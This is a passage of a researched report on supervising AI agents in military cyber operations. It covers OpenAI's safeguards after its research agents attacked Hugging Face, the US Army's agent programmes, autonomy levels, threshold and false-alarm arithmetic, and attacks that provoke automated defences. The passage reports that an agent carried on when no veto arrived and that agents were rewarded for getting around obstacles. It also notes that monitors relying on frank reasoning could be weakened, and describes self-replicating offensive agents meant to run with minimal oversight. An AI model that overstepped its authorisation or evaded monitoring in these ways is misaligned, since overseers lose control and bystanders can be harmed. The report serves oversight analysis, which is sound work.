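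A military force would also find it harder to notice such an intrusion. OpenAI needed more than a week, even with the records on its own computers. A force whose software is inside a foreign network may lose contact with it for hours, and secrecy limits how many people can look for mistakes. OpenAI also had help from the victim, Hugging Face, which published a disclosure within days and helped to compare the evidence. A foreign ministry that discovers an intruder has good reasons to keep quiet, and may assume that the attack was deliberate.

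The frequency of such behaviour in OpenAI's tests is therefore a poor guide to its frequency in military use, where both the precautions and the pressures would differ. The difficulty of noticing an attack does not depend on the model or the test, so military users would face it too. A commander with the authority to recall an agent will not know to use it if nobody has reported the attack.

### What OpenAI changed

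OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since narrowed the routes by which test agents could reach other systems, added independent barriers in case one fails, and begun to extend its training against unauthorised access. That training matters because OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in earlier exercises for getting around obstacles, which encouraged them to do it again.

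The changes to supervision are more relevant here. OpenAI is extending software that checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software detects something worrying. Someone is on duty at all hours to receive the most serious alerts and can end the experiment. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

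OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. The agent that waited 40 seconds for a veto did the opposite and continued if nobody responded. With the planned rule, if a supervisor were asleep or overloaded, the result would be a delay instead of an unsupervised attack.

If both steps took the full 30 minutes, a pause would begin about an hour after detection. In July, that would have been fast enough to prevent most of the damage, since more than 11 hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's data and the first command an agent ran on its servers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says a second model, which reviews risky actions before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record it tested.

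These results are encouraging but come from OpenAI's own tests on an attack it already understood. They do not show how well the monitoring would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour. The agents' written reasoning was also unusually frank, and a monitor that reads it would have less evidence of misbehaviour if future agents were less open.

False alarms could also undermine the new rules. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and the software raises a serious false alarm about one in 1,000 of them each day. Staff would receive 20 false alarms a day and, at 30 minutes each, spend 10 hours investigating them. They might soon dismiss alerts after a quick look, or ask for a less sensitive monitor. The on-call staff on 27 June had an alert, the right test and the power to stop the run, but they let it continue.

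## US Army Cyber Command: deciding which actions agents may take alone

US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) runs and defends the Army's computer networks and attacks adversaries' networks. In April 2026, it created a small unit called Task Force Lexington to build AI agents for this work. A separate Army pilot, Project Griffin, aims to let agents respond to intruders automatically. For both, the Army has to decide which actions agents may take before a person approves them.

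### Agents in human jobs

Task Force Lexington has about eight to ten civilian and military members. Its agents fill the same work roles as people, such as data engineer, host analyst (who looks for intruders on individual computers) and exploitation analyst (who looks for ways into a target's network). The task force took about 45 days to create and train agents that mimic human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and was using agents to search the Defense Department's network for intruders.

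Each agent has a job qualification record, as a human operator would. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), the agent trains, carries out a mission while a human watches, and trains again if it makes a mistake. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents by October. The agents practise in an isolated environment before their trainers let them work on the Army's part of the network.

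Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands ARCYBER, says his staff treat each agent like a human beginner and loosen its restrictions step by step. The comparison is limited, because a human who passes an exam also has common sense that the exam does not test. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, made a similar point about offensive agents in Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. People trust a 19-year-old marine with live ammunition partly because he knows enough about the world to recognise what he shouldn't do, and Marcellino thinks current public AI lacks this knowledge. A qualification record is good evidence that an agent can do its routine work, but weaker evidence of how it will behave in an unusual situation.

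Eubank said in October that none of the agents had "strayed" so far. That is encouraging, but it is the commander's own assessment. OpenAI could have said the same on 15 July, because it did not yet know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### The governance board and the daily check

A governance board within ARCYBER decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, as Ceder reported for *Military Times*. The command already had an AI Governance Board in 2025, according to the US Army's *Forging the Future*, and this is presumably the same body. Its criteria are not public. For each task, Eubank's staff ask whether the agent can do it alone or a person still needs to check the result, according to MeriTalk (2026).

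Eubank says that, for now, all work has a human in the loop. In August he had said that humans were "in and on the loop". He may have tightened the rules since then, or he may use the terms loosely.

Every team of agents also checks in with a human team each day, but this alone doesn't put a human in the loop. If an agent searches records all day and a person reads its report in the evening, the search is already over, though it probably did no harm because it changed nothing. If the agent could disconnect machines, the same check might come almost 24 hours too late. A human is in the loop only if the agent waits for approval before such actions, and Eubank's public remarks don't include that detail.

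The agents' speed makes thorough checking difficult. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Even if a reviewer could check the work ten times as fast as the officer could do it, the check would take about 18 days, nine times as long as the agent took. The reviewer would therefore have to check only a sample.

### What Project Griffin asks for

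Project Griffin grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Executives from 14 technology companies considered a future crisis in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In August the Army asked companies to propose a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). IRON would take information from the Army's many network sensors and act on it through existing security products, such as Microsoft Defender.

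DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists the main requirements:

- Administrators can set, adjust and audit "confidence thresholds", which determine the level of response.
- The system keeps a complete record of every action it takes.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels within seconds.
- An undo function reverses the commands that agents have triggered.
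- The commands cover seven functions for now, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching, which means repairing flaws in software.

To use invented figures, IRON might be allowed to block an address for an hour if it is at least 60% confident that the address is hostile, and to cut a server off from the network if it is at least 95% confident that an intruder controls it. Below those thresholds, a person decides. An administrator could raise the second threshold to 99%, which would make automatic disconnections rarer but give some intruders more time.

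The kill switch stops only actions that are still pending. If the software acts as soon as it reaches a threshold, the switch has nothing to stop, so the software would need a built-in delay before the more serious actions. "Within seconds" also describes only the last part of the time an operator takes to intervene.

### What exists so far

Most of these features are requirements, not working software. The table shows the public status of the Army's defensive projects in late October 2026.

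| Project or feature | Public status |
|---|---|
| Panoptic Junction, an AI system that monitors networks | A year-long pilot was planned in 2025, and the Army reports a detection rate of roughly 90% |
| Task Force Lexington's agents | Working on the Army's network under human supervision |
| IRON's automatic responses | The Army has chosen two companies for a pilot |
| Thresholds, kill switch and undo function | Requirements from August, with no public test results |
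| Agents that deceive intruders, and automatic tests of the Army's defences | Planned, with no public date |

The Army received 108 submissions for IRON and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. The pilot is worth a combined $2.6 million, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). A World Wide Technology executive called it a prototype. ARCYBER's Task Force Secure, a different unit from Lexington, will run the capability.

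Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that letting agents respond automatically within limits set by a human is "something we haven't done". In August he had said that agents would respond together with a human operator or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", and that this raised policy and legal questions (AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*). The Army is still working out which responses to allow. Eubank thinks the obstacle may be human, asking "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" (The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*).

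### Offensive agents

Eubank says ARCYBER uses its agents to attack networks as well as defend them, but he hasn't publicly described an attack. Some agents act as a "red team", simulating attackers to test the Army's own defences. GHOSTCREW, a tool for human red teams, predicts likely attack routes and leaves the final decision to the operator, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025).

On 19 October 2026 The Intercept reported on documents that the Army had sent to potential contractors about a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarises the documents, which describe agents that may not exist yet. The agents would enter an adversary's network, find targets and disable or delete them, mainly on offensive missions. They would report back as little as possible and destroy themselves afterwards.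 One slide describes an agent on a laptop that finds other devices by itself and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

According to the project's web page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Eubank was describing current work and the page describes a future tool, so the two don't conflict. But if contractors build the tool to this specification, people will probably be out of the loop for most of what it does once inside a network.

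Operators could authorise attacks in advance by giving the agents triggers that set what to attack and where. These triggers could be as strict as Stuxnet's or much looser, but they may not restrict the route an agent takes to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the adversary was using the utility's computers, and shut the utility down on the way.

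Stealth also makes control harder. Each message between an agent and its operators gives the adversary a chance to detect the agent, but without communication the operators cannot stop it. An agent that erases itself may also erase the evidence its commanders need to find out what it did. IRON would have an audit trail and an undo function. No comparable requirement for ECHOTRIBBLE is public, and the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive does not impose one because it excludes cyber operations.

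The Army assessed 65 proposals in early October. On 8 October it chose one candidate for a future contract, according to KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, a French report that relays an American one. It isn't known whether a working tool exists. ARCYBER did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage. Nothing public shows that ARCYBER has used an AI agent against an adversary, or who would have to approve such an attack.

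### Five levels of autonomy

The public record does not show how ARCYBER's board sorts tasks, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a five-level scheme that such a board could use.

| Level | What happens | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | A person acts, perhaps with information from the machine | Does the work |
| 1. Advisory | The machine proposes, and a person decides and acts | Does the work |
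| 2. Approved autonomy | The machine prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it | In the loop |
| 3. Bounded autonomy | The machine acts within limits that people set in advance, and a person can halt it and checks a sample afterwards | On the loop |
| 4. Full autonomy | The machine acts, and people learn of it later or never | Out of the loop |

Ghanem argues that most disputes about human oversight are about whether it means level 2, where a person judges each action, or level 3, where a person judges a class of actions beforehand. An example of such a class is "block any single outside address for up to an hour, at most 50 times a day". Ghanem calls such limits an action envelope.

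Five properties of an action determine the highest level it may have:

- how much harm a mistake would do
- how quickly someone can undo it
- how long a person needs for a review, compared with the time available
- whether an independent check can confirm that the action is right
- whether an adversary can influence the information behind it

Ghanem considers the ability to undo an action the most important of these. Alert sorting can reach level 4 because it changes nothing on the network. People must always decide whether to change the envelope and whether to replace or retrain a model. At level 2, reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, which is a sensible guard against automation bias.

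Ghanem presents the scheme as a conceptual framework, and it has not been tested. He predicts that at high volumes, checking a sample of actions at level 3 will catch more mistakes than approving every action at level 2, and he describes what result would prove him wrong. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for "low" and "high" harm, so two military commands could apply the same scheme and reach opposite decisions.

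Level 3 is for actions that cannot wait for human review, yet it is also meant to let a person veto them in real time. When software blocks an address in 50 milliseconds, nobody can veto that block, and a supervisor can only stop later ones. The supervisor is therefore on the loop for the series of actions but out of the loop for any single fast one.

### Four defensive actions

The next table applies the scheme to four actions a defender might consider. Ghanem discusses close equivalents of the first three, and the fourth extends his reasoning.

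| Action | What a mistake could cause | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating an ordinary laptop | One employee can't work | 3, if automatic reconnection works in tests |
| Changing a firewall rule | Legitimate users lose access | 3 for blocking one address with an expiry time, 2 for a broad or permanent change |
| Patching a server | The programs on it stop working | 3 with independent tests, a trial on a few machines and automatic rollback, otherwise 2 |
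| Disconnecting a command system | Units miss orders or warnings | 2, or 1 if an adversary may have planted the evidence and no independent check exists |

Two actions of the same kind can fall into different levels. A firewall rule that blocks one foreign address for an hour is a small matter, but one that blocks a whole country may cut off an army base there. A board that approved "firewall changes" as a single task would have approved both.

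The fourth row depends on how one reads Ghanem's rule. The rule allows level 3 if an action is quick to undo and there is no time for a review, without mentioning harm. Software can reconnect a command system in a second, so a literal reader could put disconnecting one at level 3. But Ghanem also says level 3 is for actions with limited consequences, which should exclude the disconnection. Whoever writes the envelope would be wise to list such systems by name.

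### When acting at once is better than waiting

A simple calculation shows why a laptop and a command system need different thresholds. Let p be the probability that a threat is real, F the harm from acting on a false alarm, and L the loss from waiting for a person. The calculation assumes that the person would decide correctly and that acting at once would prevent the whole loss.

If the software acts at once, it causes harm only when the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it waits, there is a loss only when the threat is real, so the expected cost is p × L. Acting at once is better when

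(1 − p) × F < p × L, which means p > F / (F + L).

Suppose that, if the threat is real, waiting does 50 units of harm in both cases. Disconnecting a command system by mistake does 200 units of harm, so the threshold is 200 / 250 = 0.80. Isolating a laptop by mistake does 10, so the threshold is 10 / 60, or about 0.17. If the software is 50% sure, it should isolate the laptop (an expected harm of 5, against 25 for waiting) but leave the command system to a person (100 against 25).

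The threshold depends on how accurately and quickly the officer reviews alarms. If a tired officer approves half of all false alarms, waiting for review prevents only half of the damage from acting on them, and the threshold for the command system falls to 100 / 150, or about 0.67. If the officer answers so quickly that waiting loses only 10 units, the threshold rises to 200 / 210, or about 0.95. The case for automation is therefore weaker when reviewers are accurate or fast. The Army could get some of the benefit of automation by putting more people on the night shift.

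Choosing the numbers is hard because nobody can say exactly how many laptops are worth one missed order. But an administrator who sets a threshold of 0.80 has implicitly decided that a false alarm is four times as bad as waiting, and it is better to discuss that ratio openly.

### The missing false-alarm rate

A threshold is useful only if the software's confidence is accurate. Pugh said in October that Panoptic Junction detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, and FedTech reported 87% for the prototype a year earlier. Neither report includes the false alarm rate, and without it the detection rate is very little help in judging whether an alarm is likely to be real.

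Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 100 of them malicious. Software with a 90% detection rate finds 90 of them. The table shows how many false alarms come with those 90, and whether an average alarm would justify the two actions from the previous example.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Isolate a laptop (above 17%)? | Disconnect a command system (above 80%)? |
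|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | No | No |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% | No | No |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% | Yes | No |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% | Yes | Yes |

The detection rate is the same in every row. Even software that flags only one in 1,000 harmless events would be too unreliable to isolate a laptop by itself.

The share of real alarms also changes with the number of attacks. On a quiet day with 10 malicious events, fewer than half of the alarms in the last row would be real. A threshold that suited a week of heavy attacks would then disconnect command systems because of false alarms. An administrator would have to check regularly whether 80% of the alarms given 80% confidence are still real.

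It's also unclear what "success rate" means. It probably means the share of attacks that the software found in some test, so the result depends on how hard those attacks were to find. If it meant the share of all events that the software classified correctly, 90% would be a very poor result, because software that called everything harmless would be right 99.99% of the time in this example.

### The argument from speed

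Supporters of automatic responses argue that people are too slow, an argument that predates AI agents. The Software Engineering Institute's *Man-on-the-Loop Architecture Research and Prototyping* (2018) cites a 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, which found that the scale and speed of cyberattacks would overwhelm defences with a human in the loop. The institute was working on software that analyses intelligence data, and its client wanted enough confidence in the software that staff would not feel "impelled to jump back into the loop". Given the experiments on automation bias, that goal is risky unless the confidence comes from tests.

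Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), told a conference that the military needs AI to make some defensive decisions "on-the-fly" because adversaries use AI. He would automate 75 to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work so that people can concentrate on harder cases. According to MeriTalk, he expects a gradual change in which people at first approve each response rule that AI proposes, and later some rules take effect immediately. He also said the Defense Department was not ready to let AI decide independently at scale, because it doesn't yet know how to certify such decisions or prevent adversaries from hijacking the AI.

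An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief makes the case more strongly. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, so a defender who waits for a human to review a repair may be too late. The essay also argues that a reviewer who cannot properly check the machine's work slows the response without making it safer.

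Its best example, which does not involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain American government computer systems. Microsoft paid people in the United States, called "digital escorts", to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering, so they could prevent very few mistakes, even though an American was formally in the loop for every change.

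Wanda Jones-Heath, the principal cyber adviser of the Department of the Air Force, takes the opposite position. She said in October 2026 that AI can present information, but "The human must always make a decision" (MeriTalk). She also worries that operators will lose their skills if AI does all the work. Taken literally, her rule would prohibit the automatic blocking that defenders already use every day. If a human decision made in advance counts, her rule is compatible with level 3, and she may disagree with Hermann less than it seems.

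The speed argument is strongest for repairs and temporary blocks, where waiting is harmful and a mistake usually does little damage, but it can also apply to more serious actions. If faster attackers raised the loss from waiting from 50 to 500 units, the threshold for disconnecting a command system would fall from 0.80 to about 0.29. That is still far above the 8% in the second row of the table, so speed cannot make up for software that is usually wrong. The Zero Day Clock is also weak evidence about responses other than patching, because it measures how soon someone attacks somewhere, not how fast an intruder moves through a particular network.

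Jones-Heath's concern about skills remains even if Hermann is right about speed. Operators who no longer handle routine cases may be less prepared for the difficult ones that software passes to them. Ghanem proposes scheduling practice without the software and measuring how many planted faults people find. This practice uses some of the time automation saves, and a busy command may be tempted to skip it.

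### What undo can restore

IRON's undo function would reverse a command, but not everything that happened in the meantime. If software wrongly cuts off a supply system, one click may reconnect it, but any trucks that left without fuel will still be on the road. Rolling back a faulty patch restores the old program, but may not recover the data the patch damaged.

The loss from a mistake therefore depends on how soon somebody notices it. Suppose a supply system outage causes a loss of 2 units a minute. If staff undo it after 5 minutes, the false alarm causes a loss of 10 units, the same as for the laptop. If they take 100 minutes, the loss is 200, the same as for the command system. If the loss from waiting is 50, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.80, although the button and the command are the same. An Army unit that wants to classify an action as reversible should measure how long people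 take to discover the mistake as well as how long the software takes to correct it.

The harm from an outage does not always grow steadily with time. A command system may be offline for nine minutes without consequences and then miss a missile warning in the tenth. An average harm per minute would not show this, so such systems need a separate rule.

Undoing an action can also be unsafe when the action was correct. If the software has isolated a laptop with a real intruder on it, an employee who complains about losing access may persuade a technician to reconnect it. The technician would need to see the evidence in the audit trail before reconnecting the laptop.

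Ghanem describes a case from 2025 in which an AI agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The company recovered the data from a stored copy that the deletion had not reached. IRON's undo function would similarly have to keep working if the agents malfunctioned or an intruder took them over.

### Attacks that provoke the defence

An attacker who knows that defensive software responds automatically can try to make it do harm. For instance, a hacker may be able to make the software shut down a command system by sending suspicious traffic in that system's name, so that it looks infected. This may be easier than shutting the system down directly, which may require getting past several layers of protection. Automatic strike-back has the same weakness, except that here the victim is the defender's own network.

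The earlier base-rate calculation assumed that false alarms are accidents. In the last row of that table, 90 alarms are real and 10 are false. If an attacker plants 400 more, only 90 of the 500 alarms, or 18%, justify a response on the machine concerned. The software may still report 90% confidence, because that figure was learned when nobody was planting alarms. The planted alarms prove that there is an attacker, but the attacker wants the machines they point to disconnected.

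An envelope could reduce the damage by letting the software isolate at most 20 machines an hour, so that an attacker could not trick it into disconnecting a whole headquarters. But the attacker could trigger 20 false alarms first and begin the real attack while the software was unable to respond. The software should therefore pass further cases to a person once it reaches the limit, which requires someone to be on duty. For important machines, the envelope could also require evidence from two separate sources, such as a network sensor and a program on the machine itself, since an attacker would then have to fake both.

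Attackers can also target the agents themselves. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would make it easier to attack. An intruder who took over IRON would control software that can block traffic and change servers across the Army's network. Even without taking over IRON, an attacker could run up the Army's bill for AI models by setting off thousands of alarms that agents have to investigate. The Army wants its future deception agents to do something similar to adversaries by making them waste tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI models.

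The Army's solicitation requires IRON to distinguish real threats from false positives, but a test with ordinary traffic and attacks would not show whether someone can provoke it into a harmful response. ARCYBER already has agents that play the attacker. Before any automatic response goes live, it could have them try to make IRON disconnect something important on a copy of the network, and count how often they succeed.
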